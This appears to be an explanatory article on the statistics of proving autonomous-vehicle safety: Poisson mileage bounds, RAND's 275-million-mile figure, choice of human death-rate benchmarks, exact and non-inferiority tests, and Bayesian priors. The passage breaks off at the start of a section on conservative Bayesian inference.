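# How many test miles would show that autonomous vehicles kill fewer people than human drivers: Poisson bounds and reliability-growth models

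## What has to be shown, and against which human death rate

An autonomous vehicle is a road vehicle driven by software instead of a person. One of the main hopes for these vehicles is that they will kill fewer people than human drivers do. The obvious test is to let them drive and count the deaths, but this is difficult because human drivers kill so few people per mile. In the United States, about one person dies in traffic for every 100 million miles that vehicles travel. The average licensed driver covers a little under 14,000 miles a year, based on 2024 figures from the National Safety Council, a non-profit safety body. At that rate, one driver would take about 7,000 years to cover 100 million miles.

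A test fleet accumulates miles quickly, but not quickly enough to make deaths common. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report with the best-known calculations on this subject, Kalra and Paddock imagined a fleet of 100 vehicles running day and night, all year, at an average of 25 miles per hour. It would cover 21.9 million miles a year. If its software were twice as deadly as human drivers, the fleet would still have a 62 percent chance of getting through its first year without killing anyone, and a 38 percent chance of getting through two. One or two years without a death would therefore be very weak evidence of safety.

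Those percentages come from the Poisson model, which assumes that events occur independently and at a constant average rate per mile. Multiplying the rate by the distance gives the expected number of events, m. The probability is then e^(−m) that none will occur and e^(−m) × m^k / k! that exactly k will.

Proofreading provides a simple example of the other statistical terms. Suppose a publisher's books have always averaged one misprint per 100 pages, and a new proofreader may be better. The publisher checks 100 pages of the new proofreader's work and finds no misprints. At the old rate, this would happen by luck 37 percent of the time (e^(−1)), so it is weak evidence of improvement. After 300 clean pages the figure falls to 5 percent (e^(−3)), and the publisher can say with 95 percent confidence that the new proofreader leaves fewer than one misprint per 100 pages. One per 100 pages is the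 upper confidence bound, the highest rate still compatible with the record at the stated confidence level. A 95 percent confidence level means that a publisher who always sets bounds this way will set them too low at most one time in twenty. It does not mean that this proofreader has a 95 percent chance of being better, since that probability also depends on what the publisher believed about proofreaders beforehand.

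Now suppose the newcomer is twice as good as the old proofreader and leaves only one misprint per 200 pages. A sample of 300 pages will contain 1.5 misprints on average, and the newcomer will leave none, and so pass the test, only 22 percent of the time. That 22 percent is the power of the test, the probability that it will detect an improvement that really exists. Power rises with the size of the sample and with the size of the improvement. A newcomer who left one misprint per 1,000 pages would pass 74 percent of the time.

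For vehicles, confidence levels limit the risk of a false positive, which means concluding from the data that the software is safer than human drivers when it is not. Researchers usually hold that risk to 5 percent, or 95 percent confidence, but Kalra and Paddock note that the car industry sometimes uses 50 percent confidence for vehicle components.

A constant-rate claim applies to one release, a fixed version of the driving software and hardware, and is based on the miles that release has already driven. A growth projection fits a curve to the decline in failures so far and extends it to future miles, assuming that engineers will keep removing faults.

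### The national rate and how it moves

Either kind of claim needs a benchmark, the human death rate that the autonomous vehicle has to beat. Kalra and Paddock used the US rate for 2013, when 32,719 people died on the roads, or 1.09 per 100 million miles. From that rate they calculated their most quoted result, that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that it matched human drivers.

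The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency that keeps the census of fatal crashes, has since published a similar figure. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) gives a statistical projection of 36,640 deaths for the latest full year, a rate of 1.10 per 100 million miles. The latest year with a reported count is 2024, for which NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026) gives 39,254 deaths in 3,294 billion miles, a rate of 1.19.

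The human death rate was nearly the same in 2013 and 2025, but it changed considerably in between. *Fatality Facts 2024* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), shows the yearly rate falling from 3.35 deaths per 100 million miles in 1975 to a low of 1.08 in 2014. It then rose to 1.38 in 2021, during the pandemic, before falling again. An autonomous fleet with a rate of 1.2 would have been well below the human rate in 2021 but above it in 2025. The human rate may still be falling. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* (November 2026) gives an estimate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026, down from 1.05 in the same months of 2025. A test long enough to provide evidence about deaths can easily span several such changes.

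Revisions matter much less. IIHS now lists 32,894 deaths and a rate of 1.10 for 2013, slightly above the numbers that Kalra and Paddock had. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities in 2024* (2025) gave 39,345 deaths, 91 more than the later count. Definitions matter more than revisions. NHTSA counts people who die within 30 days of a crash on a public road, whereas the National Safety Council allows a year and includes deaths off public roads. The council's total for 2024 is 42,789, which makes the rate 1.30.

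Kalra and Paddock treated the benchmark as a known number, and said that this made their mileages a best case. For the country as a whole the simplification is harmless, because chance moves a count of 36,640 deaths by only about half a percent. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, found something similar for crashes that set off an airbag. It held its own record fixed at 34 such crashes in 71.1 million miles and varied the mileage behind the human benchmark. Beyond 100 million benchmark miles, the confidence interval hardly changed, because nearly all the uncertainty came from Waymo's own smaller record.

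A benchmark based on a single city fits the place better but is noisier, because the city has few deaths. The District of Columbia had 47 road deaths in 2024 and an estimated 25 in 2025, lowering its death rate from 1.37 to 0.75. Chance alone typically moves a count of 25 by about five in either direction, which is a fifth of the benchmark.

### Deaths, fatal crashes and vehicles in fatal crashes

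The rate for a single year of crashes also depends on what one counts. The National Safety Council lists the three counts for 2024, the last of which is its own estimate. Dividing each count by the miles travelled gives its rate.

| Unit | Number in 2024 | Per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| People killed | 39,254 | 1.19 |
| Fatal crashes | 36,297 | 1.10 |
| Vehicles in fatal crashes | 55,620 | 1.69 |

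Some crashes kill more than one person, and these deaths violate the Poisson model's assumption that events are independent. The fatal crash is therefore the better event to model, but with an average of 1.08 deaths per fatal crash, counting deaths instead introduces only a small error.

The difference between counting crashes and counting crashed vehicles causes more trouble. The operator of an autonomous fleet knows how far its own vehicles drove and how many of them crashed, so its record gives crashed vehicles per mile. Official summaries of human driving often count crashes instead. Waymo illustrates the mismatch with two human-driven cars that each travel 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, or 0.5 crashes per 100 miles, but two crashed vehicles, or 1 per 100 miles. An autonomous car that drives 100 miles and then collides with a car outside its fleet also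 has a rate of 1 crashed vehicle per 100 miles. It appears twice as dangerous as the human drivers if that rate is compared with their 0.5 crashes per 100 miles.

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2023) describes comparing a fleet's crashed-vehicle rate with the human crash rate as a common mathematical error in research on autonomous vehicles. The error is large when crashes of every severity are counted, because in 2022 the US had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles. For fatal crashes the vehicle rate is about 1.5 times the crash rate, which is still enough to reverse a conclusion. A fleet whose vehicles were in fatal crashes 1.4 times per 100 million miles would look 27 percent worse than human drivers on the crash rate of 1.10, but 17 percent better on the vehicle rate of 1.69, which is the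 right comparison.

The national death rate and a fleet's death rate count deaths differently. When two human drivers collide and one person dies, the national rate spreads that death over the miles of both cars. If one of the cars belongs to a small autonomous fleet, the whole death counts against the fleet's miles alone. Waymo points out that a fleet's rate of injured people per mile would therefore drop as the fleet grew, even if its vehicles crashed as often as before. A rough correction is to count every death in full against each vehicle in the crash, which raises the human figure for 2024 from 1.19 to about 1.8. Kalra and Paddock chose the uncorrected rate partly because all travel might one day be autonomous, and it would be the right measure then. For a few thousand vehicles among human drivers, it is about a third too low, which makes it harder than it should be for the fleet to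 show that it is safer.

Kusano and colleagues, all at Waymo, use a per-vehicle benchmark of 2.23 passenger vehicles in fatal crashes per 100 million miles, excluding motorways. They also show how uncertain a rate based on one fatal crash is. One in 10 million miles is a rate of 10 per 100 million, more than four times the benchmark, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.3 to 55.7. For one in 100 million miles, the interval is 0.03 to 5.6. Both intervals contain 2.23, so neither rate is distinguishable from the benchmark.

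### Roads and places

The figure of 2.23 is higher than the 1.69 in the table partly because it is based on 2022, a deadlier year, and partly because it excludes motorways, which are by far the safest roads per mile. NHTSA's *Early Estimates of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate by Sub-Categories* (2026) gives death rates by type of road. The lowest and highest monthly values for 2025 follow, in deaths per 100 million miles. Interstates are the main motorway network, and arterials are the other major through roads.

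| Road | Urban | Rural |
|---|---|---|
| Interstates | 0.40–0.60 | 0.51–0.80 |
| Arterials | 1.09–1.29 | 1.52–2.08 |
| Collectors and local streets | 0.68–0.91 | 1.65–2.34 |

A fleet that drove only on urban interstates could have half the national death rate even if it were no safer than human drivers on the same roads. Driving only on city arterials would not lower a fleet's rate in this way.

Death rates vary as widely between places as between types of road. NHTSA's state estimates for 2025, in deaths per 100 million vehicle miles, run from 0.47 in Rhode Island and 0.57 in Massachusetts to 1.59 in New Mexico. Arizona's rate is 1.50 and California's is 1.11. But a state's death rate is a poor guide to its cities. Waymo's human benchmark for crashes in which someone is seriously injured or killed is 0.39 vehicles per million miles in San Francisco and only 0.10 in Phoenix, even though Arizona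 has the higher death rate.

For this reason, Waymo advises against using a national average. It builds its benchmarks from police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, then weights them towards the districts where its cars drive most, since crash rates are generally higher in the denser parts of a city. The adjustment leaves out some factors, such as time of day. Crash rates are higher late at night, but the available data on human mileage are annual averages, so Waymo cannot match its benchmark to the hours its taxis operate.

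### Which human drivers

The human death rate also depends on which drivers are counted. Waymo compares its cars with all human drivers in the area, including drunk and distracted ones, because it argues that this measures the cars' effect on the status quo. The comparison is reasonable, but it sets an easier standard than many people have in mind when they hear "safer than a human driver".

Sober drivers would be a harder test. According to NHTSA, 30 percent of road deaths in 2024 occurred in crashes in which at least one driver or motorcyclist was over the alcohol limit of 0.08 grams per decilitre. Excluding those deaths but keeping the mileage the same lowers the rate from 1.19 to 0.83. This is a rough estimate of the risk with a sober driver, and it is too low because drunk drivers account for some of the miles and sober drivers are also involved in crashes that drunk drivers cause. A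 proper calculation needs the mileage of drunk drivers, which Waymo says is hard to estimate locally. In its studies of collision avoidance, Waymo has used an even stricter standard, an unimpaired driver whose eyes are on the developing conflict, but it cannot turn this into a crash rate because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state.

An autonomous fleet consists of modern vehicles with modern crash protection, so some of its advantage over the average car may come from the vehicles rather than the software. NHTSA estimates that 12,980 people died in passenger vehicles at least ten years old in 2025, and 7,510 in newer ones, but without the mileage of each group these counts do not show how much safer a mile in a newer car is. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million of its miles, which found 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims than for human drivers overall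 and 90 percent fewer than for drivers of cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Those percentages imply that the newer cars had roughly a fifth fewer such claims than the average car, although rounding allows anything from about 10 to 30 percent. The same gap may not hold for deaths, and part of it may arise because people who buy new cars drive differently.

The human death rate also depends on the type of vehicle. NHTSA's *Quick Facts 2024* reports 28 motorcyclists killed per 100 million motorcycle miles, against 1.05 occupants of passenger cars per 100 million car miles. Without motorcyclists' deaths and motorcycle miles, the overall rate for 2024 would be 1.01. Kalra and Paddock included motorcycles, arguing that some riders might switch to autonomous cars and that such cars might hit fewer of the remaining riders. They acknowledged that excluding motorcycles would lower the benchmark and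 so require more test miles. Excluding every motorcyclist's death would also remove too much, because some motorcyclists die in collisions with cars, and if an autonomous car killed one, that death would count in its own rate.

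## Miles needed if the death rate is constant

Suppose that one release kills people at a constant average rate of r per mile, and that nothing about it changes while it drives. Under the Poisson model, the chance that it covers n miles without killing anyone is e^(−rn). A clean record shows at confidence level C that the true rate is below r if this chance is no more than 1 − C. Setting e^(−rn) equal to 1 − C and solving for n gives:

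n = −ln(1 − C) / r

At 95 percent confidence the numerator is 3.0, so the fleet has to drive three times the average distance human drivers cover per death. Reliability engineers have long used a similar shortcut, the "three times rule", which STAT COE (2013), a US military centre for test planning, calls a popular rule of thumb for testing the mean time between failures. At the 2013 rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers cover 92 million miles per death. Three times that distance is about 275 million miles, the well-known figure from the RAND report.

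Kalra and Paddock derived the number slightly differently, treating each mile as a separate trial with a probability F of failure, so the chance of n miles without a failure is (1 − F)^n. When F is about one in 100 million, the two formulas give the same answer.

The mileage needed depends heavily on the confidence level. The last column below uses RAND's hypothetical fleet of 100 cars, which drives 21.9 million miles a year.

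| Confidence | Deaths expected from human drivers | Miles without a death | Time for 100 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 64 million | 2.9 years |
| 75% | 1.39 | 127 million | 5.8 years |
| 95% | 3.00 | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| 99% | 4.61 | 422 million | 19.3 years |

The 50 percent confidence level that car makers sometimes use for components would be a poor standard here, because a fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would pass half the time.

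The same formula gives an upper bound on the death rate of a fleet that has driven n miles without a death, which is 3.0/n at 95 percent confidence. After 100 million miles without a death, the bound is 3.0 deaths per 100 million miles, nearly three times the human rate, and after a billion it is 0.30. In 2016 Google had the longest record, with 55 cars that had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Fortune (2016) quoted Paddock as saying that even 10 million miles would not allow statistical conclusions about safety and reliability. This is right for deaths, since human drivers would have a 90 percent chance of covering 10 million miles without one, but it is too strong for injuries, because by RAND's own calculation 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough for a conclusion.

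The required distance is inversely proportional to the benchmark rate. The estimated rate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026 requires 294 million miles without a death, the 2024 rate of 1.19 requires 252 million, and the rough sober-driver rate of 0.83 requires 361 million. A small fleet among human drivers is better compared with the rate of 1.69 vehicles in fatal crashes per 100 million miles, which requires only 177 million miles in which no fleet vehicle is in a fatal crash. By that standard, RAND's figure is about 50% too high. The calculations below use 1.09 so that they can be compared with RAND's.

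Showing a larger improvement over human drivers takes more miles. *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2025) puts the human death rate at 1.42 per 100 million miles and sets a target of half that. It then doubles the required distance as a safety factor, to 844 million miles without a failure. Half that distance would be enough to establish the target at 95 percent confidence, and doubling it raises the confidence to 99.75 percent. But a fleet that exactly met the target would have only a 1 in 400 chance of passing this test.

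### Records that include deaths

Even a very safe fleet will eventually kill someone, and the test then needs a rule for records that are not clean. If human drivers would cause m deaths on average over the test distance, the chance that they would cause k or fewer is:

e^(−m) × (1 + m + m²/2 + … + m^k/k!)

The exact Poisson bound is the m at which this chance falls to 5 percent. For one death, solving e^(−m) × (1 + m) = 0.05 gives m = 4.74. Dividing m by the human death rate converts it to miles.

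| Deaths allowed | Deaths expected from human drivers | Miles needed | Chance that a fleet twice as safe passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 275 million | 22% |
| 1 | 4.74 | 435 million | 31% |
| 2 | 6.30 | 578 million | 39% |
| 3 | 7.75 | 711 million | 46% |
| 12 | 19.44 | 1,784 million | 82% |

The first death adds 160 million miles to the test, the second 142 million and the third 134 million. An assessor who also had reliable evidence from before the test would get different numbers. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) shows this for the extra miles needed after a first death.

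The last column shows why 275 million miles is a minimum but a bad plan. A fleet with half the human death rate would fail the zero-death test about four times in five. In general, a fleet with a fraction s of the human death rate passes with probability 0.05^s, which is 9 percent for a fleet 20 percent safer than human drivers and 55 percent for one 80 percent safer. To have an 80 percent chance of passing, a fleet would have to be about 93 percent safer.

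The developer has to choose a row of the table before the test starts. Suppose the developer instead aims for 275 million miles without a death, extends the test to 435 million if someone dies, and extends it again after a second or third death. Each stage on its own has a 5 percent risk of passing a fleet that is no safer than human drivers, but the chance that such a fleet passes at one of the four stages is nearly 11 percent. Statisticians have methods for tests with several planned stages, but these require a stricter standard at each stage and therefore more miles.

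It can take far fewer miles to find evidence that a fleet is *more* dangerous than human drivers. Kalra and Paddock note that this test compares the human rate with the lower confidence bound on the fleet's rate instead of the upper one. At the human rate, a fleet has only a 5 percent chance of causing its first death within 4.7 million miles, or its second within 33 million. A death in the first few million miles is therefore fairly strong evidence that a fleet is more dangerous, although driving that far without one is almost no evidence that it is safer.

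### RAND's three questions

The zero-death calculation answers the first of Kalra and Paddock's three questions. The second is how far a fleet must drive to estimate its own death rate to a given precision. If a fleet has caused x deaths, the standard error of that count is about √x, or 1/√x as a fraction of the count. A 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side. Keeping the interval within 20 percent of the estimate therefore requires data on (1.96/0.2)², or about 96, deaths. At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years of driving for the 100-car fleet.

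Halving the width of the interval quadruples the distance. By the same formula, estimating the death rate to within 10 percent takes about 35 billion miles, and estimating it to within 5 percent takes about 141 billion. The distance also rises as the fleet gets safer, because the precision depends on the number of deaths observed. A fleet with half the human death rate would need 17.6 billion miles to estimate its rate to within 20 percent.

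Fortunately, nobody needs a precise death rate in order to know that it is lower than the human one. That was RAND's third question, and here a safer fleet needs fewer miles. Let H be the human death rate and λ the fleet's true rate. After n miles, the uncertainty in the fleet's measured rate is about √(λ/n). For 95 percent confidence that the fleet is safer, the gap between H and λ has to be 1.645 times this uncertainty. (The multiplier is smaller than 1.96 because the test looks for a difference in one direction only.) Solving for n gives:

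n = λ × (1.645 / (H − λ))²

For a fleet 20 percent safer than human drivers, the death rate λ is 0.872 per 100 million miles and the required distance n is 5 billion miles, or about 225 years of driving for 100 cars. The fleet has only a 50 percent chance of passing a test of this length, because the calculation assumes exactly the expected number of deaths, and a few more deaths by chance would make the fleet fail. To raise this chance, called the test's power, to 80 percent, Kalra and Paddock added 0.842 to the z-score of 1.645, which lengthened the test to 11 billion miles, or 518 years for the same 100 cars.

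If the fleet is only 5 percent safer, the same formula gives 215 billion miles and nearly 10,000 years. The formula divides by the square of the gap between the human and fleet death rates, so a gap a quarter as wide multiplies the distance by 16. The fleet's slightly higher death rate accounts for the rest of the increase.

Kalra and Paddock made the same calculations for reported injuries and crashes. The table gives their results for all three questions, with the time for 100 cars in brackets.

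| Goal, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show that the rate is no higher than the human one, with no events | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
| Estimate a rate equal to the human one to within 20% | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
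| Show a 20% improvement, with 80% power | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before putting the cars on sale. For deaths, they based this conclusion on the number of miles required and the time needed to drive them. The mileage is a statistical result that applies to a fleet of any size. The time assumes a fleet of 100 cars, more than any developer had in 2016, and doubling the fleet would halve it.

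The test would also cause deaths, and using a larger fleet would not reduce them, so a developer could hardly call it a trial before release. Over 11 billion miles, a fleet 20 percent safer than human drivers would kill about 99 people, compared with about 124 for human drivers.

### Exact answers for larger improvements

RAND's formula for the third question approximates the skewed Poisson distribution with a symmetrical normal distribution. If x deaths are observed, the upper bound on the expected number is x + 1.645√x. For 30 deaths this gives 39.0, close to the exact 40.7. For ten deaths it gives 15.2 against an exact 17.0, and for one death 2.6 against 4.7. For no deaths it gives zero, which would imply a death rate of zero even if the fleet had driven only one mile.

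Kalra and Paddock say that the approximation suits counts above 30 and that an exact interval is available for smaller ones. But they plotted the mileage for improvements of up to 90 percent, and at 80 percent power, the number of deaths expected over the formula's mileage is above 30 only when the improvement is below about 31 percent. For larger improvements, the formula gives too few miles.

For an exact test, the required distance is the shortest at which a fleet no safer than human drivers has at most a 5 percent chance of passing and a fleet with the assumed improvement has at least an 80 percent chance. The results below are again for a human rate of 1.09.

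| True improvement over human drivers | Miles by RAND's formula | Miles by the exact test | Deaths allowed | Time for 100 cars (exact test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 215 billion | 222 billion | about 2,340 | about 10,000 years |
| 20% | 11.3 billion | 12.9 billion | 121 | 590 years |
| 50% | 1.13 billion | 1.78 billion | 12 | 81 years |
| 80% | 180 million | 578 million | 2 | 26 years |
| 90% | 70 million | 435 million | 1 | 20 years |

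For small improvements the correction makes little difference, and a test of 11 billion miles, RAND's headline figure, still has about 75 percent power. For a fleet twice as safe as human drivers, the formula's 1.13 billion miles gives only 58 percent power, and the developer needs 1.78 billion. For a fleet 80 percent safer, the formula gives 180 million miles, which is too few to reach 95 percent confidence even with no deaths, because human drivers would have about a 15 percent chance of covering that distance without one. A test of this kind needs at least 275 million miles, however safe the fleet is.

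Kalra and Paddock wrote that a 100-car fleet could not practically demonstrate any improvement between 5 and 90 percent. The exact test supports this statement better than RAND's own formula does. For a 90 percent improvement, the fleet would need only about three years by the formula, which a developer might accept, but 20 years by the exact test.

The number of miles needed depends more on the true improvement than on any other input. A fleet 80 percent safer than human drivers needs 578 million miles, and one 20 percent safer needs 22 times as many. Planning the test therefore requires a guess at the improvement it is meant to measure. If a developer expects an 80 percent improvement and plans for 578 million miles, but the real figure is 50 percent, the chance of success is 39 percent. A failure would not show that the fleet is no better than human drivers.

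### What the calculation assumes

All these distances assume a constant death rate and independent events, conditions that real fleets satisfy only in part. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* that software updates and changing environments can violate both assumptions, though they regard the Poisson model as a useful approximation.

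A program with the same inputs and internal state will normally do the same thing, but software on the road can still have a failure rate because traffic, weather and pedestrians vary unpredictably and occasionally create a situation that exposes a fault. The rate will differ between a quiet street and a busy junction, but the total number of deaths still follows a Poisson distribution as long as the test contains the same mixture of streets as later use.

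The standard mileage is too low when conditions change for the whole fleet at once, because shared variation always makes a record of no deaths more likely at a given average rate. Suppose that a release has a death rate of 0.2 per 100 million miles in mild years and 1.98 in severe ones, and that half of all years are severe. Its average is the human rate of 1.09. If a large fleet drove all 275 million miles within a single year, it would have a 29 percent chance of recording no deaths, compared with the 5 percent that the test is supposed to allow. Miles spread over several years are therefore stronger evidence than the same number driven in one.

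The Poisson calculation treats deaths as independent events, but deaths in the same crash are not independent. The chance of driving a given distance without a death depends on the rate of fatal crashes, which is lower than the rate of deaths. If the autonomous fleet matched the national average of 1.08 deaths per fatal crash, the distance it would have to drive without a death would rise by 8 percent, from 275 to 297 million miles.

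The correction is larger when the test allows many deaths, because crashes with several victims make the total vary more. If each of those crashes killed exactly two people, the required distance would rise by about 15 percent, and it would rise further if some killed more. A test can avoid this problem by counting fatal crashes, or vehicles in fatal crashes, and using the matching human benchmark.

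Crashes with a common cause are still a problem. Unlike human drivers, who make their mistakes separately, the cars in an autonomous fleet all run the same software. A faulty update or a cyberattack, which Kalra and Paddock list among the new risks, could cause many fatal crashes within hours. If deaths came in clusters of ten on average, a fleet with the human death rate would drive ten times as far between clusters as it would between separate deaths, and the zero-death test would need 2.75 billion miles. A long record without deaths is therefore weak evidence against such rare disasters.

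**Representative miles.** The test miles must be a fair sample of the miles to which the claim applies. Zhao and colleagues compare test driving to random testing in software engineering, where testers draw inputs from the distribution expected in actual use. Human drivers have about half the national death rate on easy roads such as urban interstates, so software no safer than they are on those roads has a 22 percent chance of covering 275 million miles without a death. Using the human rate for the same roads corrects for this, but doubles the required distance to 550 million miles. Testing on unusually difficult roads makes a fleet look worse than it would be in ordinary use.

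RAND's distances apply to cars that can drive anywhere and in any conditions a human can manage, which is why Kalra and Paddock chose national rates. They also note that developers nearly always tested with a trained operator ready to take over. If the operator prevents a fatal crash, the record makes the software look safer than it is. Developers can reconstruct what the car would have done without the intervention, but the test then depends on the reconstruction as well as on the count of deaths.

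A strict test covers a single unchanged release, so it starts again from zero whenever the developer changes the software. With a new release every two months, a developer would need about 7,500 cars driving day and night to complete 275 million miles on each release. Counting the miles of earlier releases makes the test far shorter but requires reason to believe that the new release is at least as safe as the old ones. If the software has improved steadily, the combined record overstates the current death rate, and the developer has driven more miles than the new release would have needed. If the latest update introduced a dangerous fault, the miles from earlier releases will hide it.

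Kalra and Paddock expected developers to keep improving their cars during a test that lasts years. They thought this might increase the miles required, because the technology would have changed by the end of the test.

The formulas treat the human death rate as exactly known and constant. The national rate is known nearly exactly, but it can change during the test, and even a small decline can greatly increase the miles needed. If human drivers became 10 percent safer during the test, a fleet whose death rate started 20 percent below the human rate would lose half its lead, and RAND's formula would require 45 billion miles instead of 11 billion. A rise in the human rate would shorten the test.

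Local benchmarks are themselves uncertain, so the proper method is a two-sample test, which allows for chance in both the human record and the fleet's. More driving by the fleet cannot remove the uncertainty in the human record. If that record contains only 25 deaths, as in the estimate for the District of Columbia in 2025, a fleet would need a death rate about 30 percent lower to be distinguishable from human drivers at 95 percent confidence, even after unlimited miles.

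Most of these errors make the standard mileage too low. The main exception is using the national death rate for a small fleet, which makes it too high. So 275 million miles is a strict minimum for the question Kalra and Paddock asked, but not for every fleet.

### Accepting a slightly higher death rate

It would take fewer miles to show that autonomous vehicles are at most slightly deadlier than human drivers. For this, Kalra and Paddock mention a non-inferiority test, which medical researchers use to show that a new drug is not much worse than an existing one. The test has to rule out only a death rate above the human rate plus an agreed margin. It would suit a society that was willing to admit autonomous vehicles that met this standard and expected them to turn out safer than human drivers.

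Kalra and Paddock gave no numbers, but we can calculate them with the exact Poisson method. With a margin of 20 percent, the fleet has to show that its rate is below 1.31 deaths per 100 million miles instead of 1.09. The distance it must drive without a death falls from 275 million miles to 229 million. The margin saves many more miles when the fleet's advantage is small. A fleet that is really 20 percent safer than human drivers would need 3.6 billion miles for 80 percent power, compared with 12.9 billion without the margin. One that is twice as safe would need 1.0 billion instead of 1.8 billion.

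The non-inferiority test also allows a fleet with exactly the same death rate as human drivers to pass. Such a fleet could pass the ordinary test only by chance, however far it drove, because there is no improvement to detect. With the 20 percent margin, it has an 80 percent chance of passing the non-inferiority test after about 15.7 billion miles.

This test needs fewer miles because its conclusion is weaker. A fleet that passes may still have a higher death rate than human drivers, by as much as the margin. If a fleet with a death rate 20 percent above the human one did all the driving in the United States, about 7,000 more people would die each year. Whether an earlier introduction justifies that risk is not a statistical question. The margin has to be fixed before the results are in, for the same reason that the length of the test does.

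### Earlier calculations for aircraft and the Autobahn

Others had found before RAND that testing cannot easily establish very low failure rates. In 1993 Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center made a similar argument about the computers that control aircraft and nuclear reactors, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Designers of such systems typically required a probability of failure between one in ten million and one in a billion for a mission of one to ten hours.

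Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing in ten hours, or one failure per 10 billion hours of operation. A single copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce this to 114 years, but Butler and Finelli noted that the cost of such systems rarely allowed more than ten copies. A reliable estimate would also require more than one failure, so the test would have to run even longer. They concluded that reliability-growth models could not solve the problem.

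The argument is weaker for cars because human drivers set a much lower safety standard than aviation does. At 25 miles per hour, a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is one death in 3.7 million hours, about 2,700 times as frequent as the failures in Butler and Finelli's example. They reserved the word "ultrareliability" for rates below one failure in 10 million hours. At the same speed, a fleet would need a death rate about 63 percent lower than that of human drivers to qualify.

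German engineers applied the Poisson model to road traffic using accident data for 2012, when German police recorded 3,375 fatal crashes in 709 billion kilometres of driving, or one per 210 million kilometres. They estimated that a vehicle twice as safe would have to cover about ten times this distance, or 2.1 billion kilometres (1.3 billion miles), to have an even chance of proving that it was safer. On the Autobahn, Germany's motorway network, there is one fatal crash per 662 million kilometres, and the same test would take 6.6 billion kilometres (4.1 billion miles). Motorways are a natural place to introduce automated driving because they have no junctions or pedestrians, but they are among the hardest places to prove that it saves lives because human drivers have so few fatal crashes there.

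Cars are easier to test statistically than flight computers in one respect, because a developer can put thousands of them on the road and use fares from passengers to help cover the cost of the miles. With 10,000 cars driven as RAND assumed, a fleet twice as safe as human drivers would complete its required 1.78 billion miles in about ten months. A fleet 20 percent safer would need six years to complete 12.9 billion miles. But putting 10,000 cars on public roads would, for most purposes, already amount to releasing the product.

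## How evidence from before road testing changes the mileage

Before a vehicle drives its first test mile, its developers have reviewed its design, tested its components and driven it in simulation. The mileages in the last section do not account for this evidence. A Bayesian calculation can include it, because it starts from a prior, the probability distribution that an assessor assigns to the unknown death rate before counting the test miles. The assessor then updates the prior with the test record.

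Suppose, for simplicity, that a fleet either kills people at the human rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles or is 100 times safer. The safer fleet would have a 99 percent chance of driving 69 million miles without a death, and the other fleet would have a 47 percent chance. Driving that far without a death is therefore 2.1 times as probable if the fleet is the safer one, so Bayes' theorem multiplies the assessor's odds that it is safer by 2.1. An assessor who began with even odds would finish at 2.1 to 1, or 68 percent confidence. One who began at 9 to 1, or 90 percent, would finish at 19 to 1, or 95 percent.

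This figure is the probability that the claim is true, given the record and the prior. Unlike a 95 percent confidence bound, it does not limit the risk of a false positive to 5 percent. In the example, a fleet with the human death rate would pass 47 percent of the time. The assessor accepts that risk only because such a fleet seemed unlikely before road testing.

### Priors that are meant to be neutral

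The prior matters most when there are few deaths or none. A fleet ten times safer than human drivers has a 90 percent chance of covering 100 million miles without a death, and a fleet 100 times safer has a 99 percent chance. Covering that distance without a death would therefore barely change an assessor's opinion about which of the two safety levels is more likely.

Statisticians often use standard priors meant to express no opinion. The uniform prior treats every probability of a death per mile, from 0 to 1, as equally likely. If no deaths occur in testing, it leads to the same 275 million miles as Kalra and Paddock's calculation, to within one mile. But it is an odd way to represent ignorance about a car, because it implies, before any testing, that the fleet will probably kill someone within the first few miles and has about a one in 92 million chance of being safer than human drivers.

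The Jeffreys prior, another common default, puts more weight near 0 and near 1. With this prior the fleet needs only 176 million miles without a death. Neither prior contains any information about the vehicle, yet the mileage they require differs by 99 million miles. The relative difference is much smaller when there are many deaths. With 43 deaths, the two priors require 6.40 billion and 6.33 billion miles to show that the rate is below 0.87 per 100 million, a difference of about 1%.

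### The worst prior that fits a stated belief

Conservative Bayesian inference lets an assessor use existing knowledge of the vehicle without drawing a detailed prior, which nobody could justify at every point. Instead, the assessor states a confidence θ that the death rate is no higher than an engineering goal ε. Infinitely many priors fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least support to the claim after the test. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* applied the method to this problem, and Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) developed it further in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*.

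Let H be the human death rate, and let the claim be that the fleet's rate is no higher than H. For a test without deaths, the worst prior has just two points:

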